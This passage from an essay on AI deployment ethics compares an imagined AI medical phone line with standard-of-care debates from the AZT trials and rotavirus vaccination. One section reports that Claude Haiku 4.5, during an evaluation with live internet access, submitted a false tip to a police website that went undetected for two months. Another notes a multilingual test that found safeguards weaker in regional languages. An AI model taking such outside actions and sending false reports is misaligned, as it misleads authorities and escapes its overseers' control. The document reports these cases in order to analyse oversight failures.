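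These figures can help decide where to look harder, but they cannot establish whether a particular release has protection. The index concentrates on AI, so a country that scores badly may still have a capable medicines regulator or courts that hear ordinary negligence claims. A country that scores well may have an AI oversight body that has never looked at a health service.

Private and academic scrutiny is also scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems published over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audits in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Other researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The United Kingdom, by contrast, had 524 firms selling AI assurance of some kind in 2024.

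Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they stand to gain from more demand for them. Their count also leaves out unpublished work, and two of Eticas's own audits, including the one on children at risk, were never published. But an unpublished audit is of little use to an outsider who wants to know whether a system is safe.

That audit also shows why a safety case should record which people the tests covered. The developers trained and tested the model on data that excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, but the system still scored them every month. The imagined company would make the same mistake if it tested its model on clinic patients and then took calls from parents about newborn babies.

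Poorer countries can have working protections. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups challenged the city's use of facial recognition to find fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law limited it to that list. The court had the power to stop the system, and it used these findings to rule the system unconstitutional.

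### Testing in less-used languages

A change of language can make the model itself less safe. In 2025 Singapore's government organised a safety test of AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages, with participants from nine countries. Adams and colleagues report that the systems' safeguards were weaker in regional languages than in English. Galdon Clavell and Magaard review audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India, which found that services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse with Indian faces and voices. On a phone line, speech recognition may therefore misunderstand a symptom before the model starts to answer.

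The clinics' safety case lists English as part of its context, so its error rate of 1 in 100 does not carry over to callers who speak another language. If the rate were twice as high for them, uncaught harm on the phone line would be 1 in 50, or ten times the threshold. The company might also have trouble finding reviewers who are fluent in the language and know enough medicine to recognise a dangerous answer. In that case the error rate would rise and reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors.

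Few governments require companies to test for this. Only 47 of the 135 countries in the index have any policy on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, and most of these policies promote it in general terms without placing duties on developers.

### Which legal duties follow a system abroad

The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't apply to systems sold outside the EU, because most of its duties depend on the European market. Article 2 covers companies that sell a system or put it into service in the EU, wherever they are based, and foreign companies whose system produces output for use in the EU. A Kenyan company that sells medical triage software to Spanish hospitals must therefore comply, while a Spanish company that sells the same software only in Kenya has no duties under the Act for that sale. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work, so the Spanish company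 might keep some duties if it used the software itself to run a Kenyan phone line from Madrid. Those duties would be lighter than the ones for selling such a system in Europe.

Even within the EU, some of the protections that matter most here are not yet in force. The Act classes emergency patient triage as a high-risk use and requires risk management, data governance and human oversight for it. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has delayed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing these duties. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. But the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely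 cosmetic and have mainly provided more time. A safety case for a Spanish hospital should therefore not yet count the Act's human-oversight duty as a protection.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work differently, because they apply to developers of the most powerful AI models. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

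These duties can apply to a model used abroad, since a developer's framework must address catastrophic risks wherever the victims might live. But they would do little for the callers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A phone line that wrongly reassured one caller a day would not meet this definition, however many years it ran. Only California's attorney general can seek the law's penalties, so an injured caller could not use the law to obtain compensation.

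The law of the country where people use the system may provide further protections. Adams and colleagues describe a Peruvian decree that requires a human-rights impact assessment before anyone uses AI in certain high-risk areas, including access to essential services. Ethiopia's data-protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. A company should check for such laws before assuming there are none. It should also find out whether anyone enforces them, and whether the enforcer can act against a company with no office or assets in the country.

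Contracts can apply across borders more easily than statutes. Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review medical advice binds its customers by contract, regardless of local law. But Anthropic decides whether to enforce that rule, and can change it.

### Protections that fail in rich countries

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

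The four questions help to identify monitoring as the protection that failed, even though the developer was wealthy and the city had a large police force, working courts and a free press. Something stopped the false output from doing harm, and the company was able to cut off the model's access and did so. The two-month delay matches the longer delay in the phone-line example, in which callers received 480 extra dangerous answers before anyone stopped the service.

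A company should therefore check the protections in its home market as carefully as those abroad. If its clinicians miss so many dangerous drafts that the clinics exceed the company's own risk threshold, a phone line exactly as safe as the clinics would also be too dangerous.

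## Choosing what a release is compared with

A reviewer who knows which protections the phone line lacks can estimate how much worse it is than the clinics. The company may reply that the clinics are the wrong comparison because its callers have no clinic to go to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 callers have an emergency.

| Arrangement | Emergencies that reach a hospital in time, out of 20 |
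|---|---|
| No phone service | 12 |
| The company's phone line | 15 |
| A nurse line that the district could afford | 17 |
| The company's clinics at home | 19 |

The first row is not zero because people without a doctor still recognise many emergencies themselves. The phone line is better than what the callers have now, but worse than what their district could give them, and worse still than what the company gives its patients at home. Whether it passes depends on which row the reviewer compares it with.

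Medical researchers have argued about the same choice since the AZT trials. They call it choosing a *standard of care*, the treatment against which they judge the care that patients or research participants get. The *descriptive local standard* is what people in a place would otherwise receive, which may be nothing. The *normative local standard* is what they should receive, given the resources actually available there. The *worldwide best standard* is the best proven option available anywhere.

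### Two disagreements in one

In "The Ambiguity and the Exigency" (2000), the philosopher Alex London separated two disagreements that participants in the AZT dispute had conflated. One was about whether researchers should look for the standard in the trial country or in the best hospitals anywhere. The other was about whether a standard of care describes what doctors do or prescribes what they ought to do. London's *Fear of the Common Good*, a chapter of his later book *For the Common Good*, sets out the four combinations, which for the AZT trials are roughly as follows.

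| | What patients in fact receive | What informed experts think patients should receive |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial country | Nothing | The best proven treatment that the country's health system could attain and sustain |
| In the best hospitals anywhere | The long AZT course | The long AZT course |

Both cells in the bottom row contain the same treatment, which helps explain the confusion. When Angell wrote that American doctors recommended AZT for all pregnant women with HIV, she could seem to be saying that researchers in Uganda must follow American practice. London points out that American practice matters only because it reflects good evidence about what works. That leaves three serious candidates.

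### The descriptive local standard

The American agencies that sponsored the trials relied on the descriptive local standard. In a passage that both Angell and Landes quote, the agencies called it "an unfortunate fact" that usual care at the trial sites included no drug to prevent transmission. On this view, a woman in the placebo group lost nothing by joining, and comparing the new drug with her usual care showed what the drug would add in her country.

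George Annas and Michael Grodin, specialists in health law and human rights, objected in 1998 that "nothing" describes what happens to these women and is not a standard of care. Lurie and Wolfe had argued that patients in these countries went without AZT because governments could not pay what the drug companies charged, not because doctors had considered the drug and decided against it.

To test the descriptive local standard, Brody imagines a rich country that gives antiretroviral drugs to nearly everyone who needs them but withholds them from a persecuted minority. Researchers then recruit their placebo group from that minority. These patients would have received nothing anyway, so the standard allows the trial, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

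A defender of the descriptive standard can answer that Uganda in the 1990s was poor and was not persecuting its pregnant women. The distinction is fair, but drawing it means abandoning that standard, because the verdict then depends on why people go without care.

A reviewer can still use what callers receive now to judge whether they would gain or lose from the release, which should not go ahead if it leaves them worse off. But this comparison cannot establish whether a gain from 12 emergencies to 15 is enough.

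### The worldwide best standard

Angell's principle of equipoise leads to the worldwide best standard, because where a participant lives does not change what researchers know about a treatment. A sponsor also cannot lower this standard by moving a trial to a poorer country. This mattered to Carel IJsselmuiden, whose letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* is quoted by London. IJsselmuiden feared that Africa would go on hosting placebo trials because colonialism and debt had left it unable to buy the best treatment, and the care it could afford was often no better than a placebo.

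London objects that the standard forbids too much. Lurie and Wolfe wanted to test a short course of AZT against the long one, but most experts expected the short course to be somewhat worse. Women who received it would also have had less than the best proven treatment, so a strict reading of the standard rules out the critics' own trial as well as the placebo trials. The standard would even stop a poor country from testing cheaper treatments on its own citizens at its own expense, so the country could only wait for prices to fall or its income to rise.

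Edward Mbidde, who chaired the AIDS research committee of the Uganda Cancer Institute, had defended the trials as Ugandans studying Ugandans for the good of their people. IJsselmuiden replied that the Tuskegee study had been Americans studying Americans. That is a good reply to the claim that local control makes a trial ethical, but it does not answer London's objection.

The critics could partly reply that a trial can meet the worldwide standard when experts are unsure whether the cheaper treatment is worse. Lurie and Wolfe had some evidence that a shorter course might work as well as the longer one, and a shorter course in Lallemant's trial later did. This reply does not help the company much, because the company has strong reason to expect its model to be less safe without a clinician.

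Benatar and Singer (2000), in *A new look at international research ethics*, doubt that "best proven treatment" is a coherent standard. Women in rich countries received a drug along with well-equipped hospitals, follow-up care and staff who spoke their language. No developing country could match all of this, and Benatar and Singer consider it arbitrary to insist on equality in the drug alone. They add that the United States, which then had 5% of the world's people and accounted for half of its health spending, was a poor model for other countries.

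Their alternative is a list of aims. Researchers should study diseases that are common where they work, obtain consent in the participants' own language, provide care that participants would not ordinarily get, and check beforehand that the local health system can and will use the results. These aims are meant to "ratchet the standard upward" from wherever it now stands. They give a direction more than a level, so two ethics committees could apply the list in good faith and still disagree about which drug a control group should receive. But the point about the package applies well to AI. If the company gives callers the same model that its clinics use, it has copied the equivalent of the drug without the rest of the package.

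### The normative local standard

In 1999 a workshop on HIV trials proposed that participants should get the highest standard of care "practically attainable" in the host country. Brody thought this was nearly right, but he worried that a country might be able to attain a treatment only by taking money from more urgent care. He therefore made justice part of the rule, proposing that researchers should not deny participants any treatment that *should* otherwise be available to them, given the practical realities of the country's health resources.

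London defends a similar standard, based on what experts judge to be the most effective treatment that the local health system could attain and sustain. His *Equipoise and Human-Subjects Research* (2001) had already adapted equipoise to fit this standard by requiring credible doubt about which of two treatments is better in a particular setting, and that no third treatment be preferable to either of them in that setting.

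This standard gives the right result for the persecuted minority, since a rich country that has the drug should be giving it to them. It also becomes more demanding as treatment gets cheaper. Brody concluded that the AZT trials were probably not unjust, though he had doubts about the Thai one. He expected later placebo trials to be harder to defend because the first ones had found affordable drugs.

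Landes's argument challenges any standard that starts from local resources. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, she writes, international lenders imposed reforms that forced or caused many poor countries to cut health care. A rule based on what such a country can afford takes the result of those policies as given. The word "should" also gives a committee much freedom. Public Citizen's *Letter in the Lancet Responding to an Article on HIV/AIDS Prevention Trials* accused the 1999 workshop and similar groups of apparently trying to weaken protections just as research was becoming global.

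Human rights law may limit that freedom. Marouf (2015) argues that some duties under the right to health allow no exceptions, even in a crisis, and that they help set a minimum for control groups. Landes's challenge is harder to answer, but a reviewer can partly answer it by counting what the sponsor could bring as well as what the country already has. Brody seems to allow for this, since his doubt about the Thai trial concerned donated supplies.

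The normative local standard gives the most sensible answers in these cases, but it is the hardest to apply because someone has to decide what people should have received.

### What the ethics codes require

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the best-known code for medical research on people and has been revised many times since 1964. From 1975 it required that every patient in a study, including those in a control group, receive the best proven treatment. During the AZT dispute, the association considered but rejected a draft that required only the best treatment that would "otherwise be available" to the patient, which is close to the descriptive local standard. Its later revisions were not consistent about which standard to use.

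| Version | When a control group may receive less than the best proven treatment |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Researchers may use a placebo where no proven treatment exists. |
| 2000 | The same, with "no treatment" added beside placebo. |
| 2002 (note of clarification) | Researchers may also use a placebo if sound scientific reasons make it necessary, *or* if the condition is minor and the placebo adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm. |
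| 2013 | Where a proven treatment exists, scientific reasons must make the weaker option necessary, *and* it must add no risk of serious or irreversible harm. |
| 2024 | The same two conditions cover any treatment "other than" the best proven one. The 2013 text had "less effective than". |

Under the 2002 note, a good scientific reason was enough by itself, so the AZT placebo groups could have qualified. London recalls that many people saw the note as a bombshell because it appeared to contradict the rule it was meant to clarify. A 2008 revision changed the "or" to "and", and later versions kept the change.

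Paragraph 33 of the 2024 text would let researchers test a new headache pill against a placebo if they could not get a reliable answer otherwise, because the control group would risk only a longer headache. It would forbid the AZT placebo groups, however good the scientific case for them, because HIV infection in a child is serious and irreversible. It makes no exception for cost or local scarcity. The paragraph also covers control groups given weaker treatments, so it would apparently forbid the one in HIVNET 012, which received a short course of AZT. It does not specify where a treatment has to be the best, but the natural reading is anywhere in the world. On that reading, the declaration has adopted the worldwide best standard for serious conditions.

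Other bodies left more room for local circumstances. In 2001 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended that control groups receive an established effective treatment whether or not the host country had it, but it allowed researchers to justify a different design to an ethics committee. In 2002 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics called for a universal standard of care "wherever appropriate". Where it was not appropriate, the minimum was the best treatment available in the national public health system, which in the poorest countries had not provided AZT. Landes warns that people may decide what is "appropriate" on economic grounds and present the decision as a scientific one.

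In 2002, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences made it a general rule that control groups should receive an established effective treatment. Its commentary allowed an exception for research on treatments meant for a country where the established one was unavailable and likely to remain so. The exception applied if comparing the new treatment with the established one would not give reliable results relevant to that country. The Council's 2016 guidelines were stricter about placebos. Where an established treatment exists, researchers may use a placebo instead only if they have compelling scientific reasons and withholding the treatment adds no more than a minor increase above minimal risk.

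These codes govern research, so they do not bind a company that is only releasing a product. The closest match in the Declaration of Helsinki is probably paragraph 37, which covers doctors who try an unproven treatment because the approved options are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. The doctors must take expert advice, weigh the risks and obtain informed consent, and researchers should afterwards study whether the treatment is safe and works. By analogy, a company can be justified in offering callers an unproven system when they have no alternative, but it must then find out whether the system helps them.

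### Comparing AI with the care people really get

Several authors have recently defended health AI by comparing it with existing care. In *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, Rowe points out that 10–15% of diagnoses in primary care are wrong, yet nobody warns patients to avoid their doctors. One in seven people in Britain now use a chatbot instead of seeing their doctor, a quarter of them because of waiting times. Rowe argues that the real comparison for that quarter is with "no access at all".

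Critics do often measure AI against an ideal doctor who is never rushed. But on Rowe's own figures, three-quarters of these users had some other reason for choosing the chatbot, and many could perhaps have seen a doctor. Rowe also reports that one in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeking professional help because of the chatbot's answers, so for them it may have replaced a consultation.

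The comparison with nothing is more plausible in rural Nigeria. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three language models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on patterns from real visits to Nigerian health centres. Two of the models sent all 100 emergency patients to hospital immediately. The third, a small open model called Llama 3.1 8B, gave 77 of them a less urgent referral, which could be fatal for someone with meningitis. Gabriel and Olawuyi still caution against treating the results as a case against using AI because, they say, the usual alternative is a health worker with limited training and no software, and even a flawed model may do much better.

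Gabriel and Olawuyi may be right, but they did not test how well the health workers do alone. A worker who would have sent a child with meningitis straight to hospital does harm if she follows a model's advice to wait. Both researchers also work for a company that runs such a service in 50 Nigerian health centres.

They also scored a more useful comparison, the rule "send everyone to hospital now", which needs no AI. When they counted missed emergencies as far worse than unnecessary referrals, the rule beat all three models. No district could follow the rule for long, because its hospitals would fill up with mild cases, and the test favoured the rule because half of the patients were emergencies. Even so, "nothing" is too weak a baseline, and a company should also compare its system with the best cheap alternative, which might be a printed checklist or a nurse's phone number.

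Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, take a position close to the normative local standard. They argue that the right to health may oblige governments to provide medical AI where evidence shows that it improves on the status quo. They would accept slightly lower quality if many more people gained access to sufficiently good care and no other practical option would do as well. They also concede that poor care may be worse than none.

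That concession matters for untested systems. Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, agree that cheap tools may help people who will not see a therapist soon, but they argue that access to an unvalidated tool is not the same as access to appropriate care. They want stronger evidence for tools that diagnose, treat or handle crises than for low-risk support. Without a test, the company behind the phone line does not know whether 15 of the 20 emergencies reach a hospital in time or only 11, which would make the service worse than having none.

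### ChatGPT Health and Americans without a doctor

People with poor access to health care in the United States are a milder counterpart to Brody's persecuted minority. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can read a user's medical records, in January 2026, it presented the product partly as help for them. *Solidarity or Segregation* (Barnhart et al., 2026) reports that more than 150 rural hospitals have closed or stopped treating inpatients since 2010, and that over 400 more are at risk. It also cites an estimate that 4.8 million more people would be uninsured in 2026 if Congress let insurance subsidies lapse.

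Barnhart and colleagues also cite a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. It advised patients with conditions such as impending respiratory failure to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. The test covered an early version of the product, and later versions may do better.

For an uninsured woman in a county without a hospital, the descriptive local standard would compare ChatGPT Health with having no doctor. Brody's standard would compare it with seeing a doctor, or at least speaking to a nurse. She should be able to do so, because the United States has the hospitals, nurses and money. The test applies even though nobody is persecuting her, because persecution only makes Brody's example vivid and the test depends on what she should have received.

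OpenAI could reply that it did not close the hospitals and that withdrawing the product would not reopen them. That is a good reason to hold governments and insurers responsible for the missing hospital, but OpenAI is still responsible for what it controls. Barnhart and colleagues recommend handing users over to human services where needed, and keeping such chatbots out of triage until they reach an agreed level of accuracy. A developer can do both. For an AI release, the normative local standard should therefore mean the best arrangement that the health system and the developer could together provide at reasonable cost, which in the opening example is the nurse line.

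### When the developer helps to cause the shortage

A developer cannot fairly use a shortage that it caused as its baseline. Suppose the district has a nurse line and closes it after buying the company's service. The company then argues that its system only has to be better than no service. The right comparison is the nurse line, which would still exist without the company. The company could also cause a shortage, though a smaller one, by hiring the district's few nurses to check its answers. Benatar and Singer warned of the same problem in medical trials, which can draw staff away from local care.

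It is harder to detect when a release prolongs a shortage. Barnhart and colleagues expect that health chatbots could make politicians complacent and delay investment in clinics, staff and insurance. They present this as a plausible risk, and nobody has yet established that it happens. A reviewer can still work out how much a delay would matter. Suppose the phone line has 1,000 callers a year, and because of it the health ministry cancels a nurse line that would have opened after two years. Over five years, the phone line gets 5 × 15 = 75 emergencies to hospital in time. Without it, 12 a year would have arrived in time before the nurse line opened and 17 a year afterwards, which also gives 2 × 12 + 3 × 17 = 75. If the nurse line would have opened after one year, the release does harm overall (75 against 80). If it would have opened after three years, the release does good (75 against 70).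 So the reviewer needs to compare the release with a forecast of the care people would get without it, because today's lack of care may not last.

Landes's argument applies more widely than either case, since she holds that rich countries share responsibility for the poverty of health systems elsewhere. If that barred every developer from a rich country from appealing to local conditions, outsiders could offer only the best version or nothing, and some callers would lose a service that helps them. Such a general responsibility seems too weak to support that rule. The case is much stronger against a company whose own pricing keeps the better version out of reach. Its callers lack that version for the reason Lurie and Wolfe gave in the case of AZT, and the company should compare the phone line with what it could offer at a price they or their government could pay.

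## Whether greater need justifies accepting greater risk

The phone line looks better when compared with no service than with the company's clinics. A developer can go further and argue that people who need help more may reasonably accept more risk to get it.

1. A risk is acceptable if the expected benefit exceeds it by a large enough margin.
2. The same product does more good where people's alternatives are worse.
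3. A larger risk is therefore acceptable where people's alternatives are worse.

Eleni Linos, who directs Stanford's Center for Digital Health, applies this reasoning to chatbots in the university's *Gen AI’s potential to transform global medical care*. She says people with an excellent doctor down the street may hold a chatbot to a high standard, but for people facing a nine-month wait, "what counts as good enough is different".

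For a product meant to save lives, write *N* for the deaths that will occur without it, *v* for the share of those deaths that it prevents, and *k* for the number of deaths it must prevent for each one it causes. The product may then cause at most

*N* × *v* / *k*

deaths. People who argue from need usually talk about *N*, but the answer depends just as much on *v* and *k*.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus infects almost every child by the age of five and can kill by dehydration. Replacing the lost fluid usually cures even severe cases, so most deaths occur where families cannot reach treatment. In 1998 American regulators licensed the first vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield. Within a year, doctors found that a few vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. The CDC later put the risk at between 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 9,500 infants,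 according to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in 1999 and stopped making it.

The table estimates the effects of giving RotaShield to 4 million infants, roughly a year's births in the United States. It uses the rounder risk of 1 in 10,000 from *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011). It also assumes that the obstruction kills fewer than 1% of affected infants in the United States and 25% in the poorer country.

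| | United States | A country where rotavirus kills 1 child in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 20 to 60 | 20,000 |
| Bowel obstructions caused by the vaccine | 400 | 400 |
| Deaths from those obstructions | Fewer than 4 | 100 |

Even in the United States, RotaShield would probably have prevented more deaths than it caused. But it would have given 400 healthy babies a dangerous obstruction each year to save a few dozen others from a disease that American hospitals can nearly always treat. In the poorer country, a vaccine that prevented only half the rotavirus deaths would have saved 10,000 children and killed 100.

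The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in 2000 that greater need justified accepting the risks of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in developing countries. He calculated that the vaccine would at worst cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year there, while rotavirus was killing about 600,000 children. He called it "imperialistic to transfer this standard of care" to a country where 1 child in 200 died of the infection.

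Poorer countries did not take up RotaShield, and Bhan and Green think the failure to test and use it there may have led to millions of deaths. That estimate is probably too high. Nobody had tested the vaccine in Africa or Asia, where oral vaccines often work less well, so *v* was unknown. Two newer vaccines came on the market in 2006, but by July 2011 no low-income country had adopted either for routine use, partly because of their price. RotaShield might have faced the same obstacles.

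The risk in developing countries was also uncertain. Irene Pérez-Schael, a Venezuelan specialist in intestinal disease, pointed out that little was known about how often intussusception occurred there, so the American risk might not apply. Her letter and one by Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata (2001) appeared together in the BMJ as *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*. She agreed with Weijer that doing nothing also has consequences, and wanted developing countries to weigh the risks and benefits and decide for themselves.

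### Loosening the age limits on newer vaccines

The makers of the two newer vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, tested each on more than 60,000 infants and found no risk like RotaShield's. Later monitoring found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in some countries and none in others. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the vaccines for children everywhere, but only if they had the first dose before 15 weeks of age and the last by 32 weeks. Intussusception is rare in the first three months of life and becomes ten times as common by six months, so if a dose multiplies every infant's risk by the same amount, a late dose causes more cases than an early one.

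The age limits excluded infants whose parents brought them late for vaccination, about a fifth to a quarter of those who received other routine vaccines in poorer countries. In *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination*, Patel, Clark and colleagues (2012) estimated how the limits affected deaths in 158 low- and middle-income countries. They calculated the deaths prevented by multiplying the rotavirus deaths at each week of age by the vaccine's efficacy and by the share of children who would have been vaccinated by then. They calculated the deaths caused by multiplying the number of vaccinated infants by the extra risk of intussusception and by the share of cases that are fatal. They assumed the risk was 5.5 times its normal level in the week after the first dose.

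| Schedule | Rotavirus deaths prevented per year | Intussusception deaths caused per year |
|---|---|---|
| With age limits | 155,800 | 253 |
| Without age limits | 203,000 | 547 |
| Difference | 47,200 | 294 |

The central estimate was that removing the limits would prevent 154 deaths for each one it caused. Even in the most pessimistic scenario, which assumed a weaker vaccine and more common, deadlier obstructions, it would prevent 24 deaths for each one caused.

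WHO's expert advisers reviewed this work in April 2012 and supported removing the limits in places where the lives saved would outnumber the lives lost. WHO's *Rotavirus vaccines* (2021) states that since 2013 the organisation has advised that children can have the vaccine up to the age of 24 months, though it still recommends giving the first dose as soon as possible after six weeks of age.

The principle behind the decision leads to different results in different countries. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, notes that relaxing the age limits would add little in developed countries because children there get their vaccines on time. In the United States, 93% of first doses of the routine vaccine given alongside rotavirus vaccine are given by 15 weeks of age, and deaths from either rotavirus or intussusception are rare. An American official who keeps the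 limits and a Malawian official who drops them can both follow the rule "allow late doses where they save far more children than they kill", so each could defend the other's decision.

The rule's result can also differ among poorer countries. In *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (2019), Clark, Tate and colleagues repeated the calculation after estimates of rotavirus deaths had fallen by more than half. They found that removing the limits would prevent about 12,000 deaths and cause 79, a ratio of 148 to 1. But in 14 of the 135 countries, including Argentina and Vietnam, the ratio was below 50 to 1, and Clark and colleagues advised local experts to check the figures.

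### Why the decision was defensible

WHO's advisers had measurements of both benefit and risk. Trials in Africa and Asia had shown that the vaccines worked there, though less well than in rich countries. The risk data were less complete because they came mostly from Australia, Mexico and Brazil. To allow for this, Patel and colleagues left out American data that showed no added risk and assumed that 25% of African infants with intussusception would die, about twice the rate in a study of nine African countries. Later studies of Rotarix in Africa found no added risk.

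A public body gave the advice, and each country made its own decision. The advisers' declarations of interests were public (WHO, *Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on immunization, April 2012*, 2012).

Dropping the age limits did not save anyone money, either. In the model by Clark and colleagues, a three-dose programme needs 260 million doses with the limits and 339 million without them. Manufacturers could gain from selling the extra doses, but the makers of three of the four approved vaccines still print age limits in their product information. WHO's advice therefore goes beyond what these manufacturers recommend, and WHO accepts no liability for how vaccines are used. A family whose child died after a late dose would have to seek compensation elsewhere, so even this well-founded decision left one external protection weak.

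The company with the phone line has none of these advantages. It has not measured how many callers its model helps or harms, it makes the decision itself, and it saves the clinicians' wages.

Releasing a less safe product to save money may be justifiable if the savings benefit the people who bear the risk. Bhan and Green consider a cheaper vaccine that is slightly less safe than the existing ones. Suppose a health ministry can afford either a vaccine that saves 1,000 children and kills 5, or a cheaper one that reaches twice as many children, saves 2,000 and kills 20. The cheaper vaccine saves 985 more children on balance, so the ministry has a good reason to choose it. The ministry would not have this reason if it bought the cheaper vaccine for the same number of children and kept the savings.

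### Places with greater need often cannot treat the harm

The risk can be larger in poorer places, as well as the benefit, although the argument from need assumes that the risk is fixed. Intussusception kills fewer than 1% of affected infants in industrialised countries, but it killed about 12% in the African study, which covered places where many families reach a hospital late.

Merck held its large trial of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq only in countries where it was confident that doctors could quickly find and treat every case of intussusception. This protected the infants in the trial, but it also made the countries with the most rotavirus deaths wait longer for evidence that the vaccine worked there.

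This objection can be met by including the extra harm in the calculation, as both modelling studies did. When Clark and colleagues made very pessimistic assumptions about access to hospitals, the ratio of benefit to harm for the whole vaccination programme fell from 369:1 to 168:1. The benefit was still far larger than the harm because rotavirus caused so many deaths.

This reply works less well for medical advice. A vaccine protects a child even if there is no hospital nearby, but a correct diagnosis may not. Linos herself notes that a model's correct recommendation of surgery or an antibiotic does not help if the patient's community has neither. Poor hospitals can therefore reduce *v* while they increase the harm.

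Suppose that for every 1,000 callers, the phone line gets three more emergencies to hospital in time, but its bad advice about medicines kills one caller. In a district where the hospital saves 80% of the emergencies that arrive in time, the line saves 2.4 lives for each death it causes. In a second district, where the hospital saves only 20%, that falls to 0.6, so the line causes more deaths than it prevents. The release is therefore harder to justify in the second district, even though the need is greater there.

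### Averages can hide people who are worse off

Some callers could do worse even if the phone line increases the total number of emergencies caught in time from 12 to 15, as in the following invented breakdown.

| Callers | Emergencies | In time without the line | In time with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a hospital | 14 | 6 | 11 |
| Near a hospital | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 15 |

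People who live near a hospital used to go straight there, but the model now wrongly reassures some of them. The company cannot justify this to those it misleads by pointing out that callers elsewhere gained more.

Rotavirus vaccination also makes some children worse off, since it kills a few who would otherwise have lived. The usual defence is that nobody can tell beforehand which children these will be, so vaccination reduces every child's overall chance of dying. That defence holds only if vaccination reduces the risk for each group identifiable in advance. This is why the 14 countries with low ratios deserve their own review, and why the company should report its results separately for different groups of callers. The company could tell people near a hospital to go there at once. All six of those with emergencies would then arrive in time, and the total would rise from 15 to 17.

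When the company cannot identify who would be harmed, it must decide how many people a product has to save for each one it kills. Patel and colleagues note that people may judge a death caused by an intervention more harshly than one caused by a failure to intervene, although some ethicists argued after RotaShield that the two are equally blameworthy. WHO's advisers, discussing vaccination in humanitarian emergencies, said that "do no harm" must always be weighed against the harm that inaction may cause.

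The case for rotavirus vaccination does not depend on this dispute, because vaccination is justified even if causing a death is 20 times as bad as failing to prevent one. The case for the phone line does depend on it, because the line helps five distant callers reach hospital in time and delays two nearby ones, a ratio of only 2.5 to 1. There is also a reason to hold the company to a stricter standard than a health ministry. A ministry has a duty to protect children from disease, so it is responsible for the deaths it fails to prevent. The company may not owe its callers any service, but once it answers the phone it has a duty not to injure them.

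### A second-best product may delay a better one

Rotavirus vaccines protect children in poorer countries less well and for less time than children in rich ones. Clark and colleagues estimate that the current three-dose schedule could prevent about 74,000 deaths among the children born in one year, and that a vaccine that worked as well as current ones do in rich countries could prevent about 146,000. If the current vaccines took away the pressure to develop a better one, the additional deaths that the better vaccine would have prevented could be about as many as the current vaccines prevent.

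A better schedule might also be possible with existing vaccines. In the model, giving the first dose soon after birth and two more with later routine vaccines prevents about as many deaths as the current schedule and causes 68 deaths instead of 201. Researchers still have to confirm in large numbers of children that such early doses are safe. A health ministry satisfied with its current ratio of deaths prevented to deaths caused might never ask for that research.

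The history of these vaccines is mostly reassuring. WHO approved two more in 2018, including Rotavac, whose Indian manufacturer had promised a price of $1 a dose. Studies in India found no added risk of intussusception from Rotavac, so in this case the cheaper vaccine was not more dangerous.

AI could delay better care in a way that a vaccine does not. Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden (2020), in *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, worry that as AI replaces health workers, fewer people will know first-hand what patients need and be able to bring that knowledge into public debate. The country would then be less able to notice that the AI is inadequate. This prediction has no data behind it, but it is a good reason to approve a second-best system only for a limited period and then compare it again with the alternatives.

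### How much risk would be too much

Bhan and Green ask "just how imperfectly safe a vaccine could be" where a disease kills many children. They can accept the risk found in Mexico of one case of intussusception per 51,000 vaccinated infants, and perhaps RotaShield's risk of 1 in 10,000, but they see no obvious upper limit on acceptable risk.

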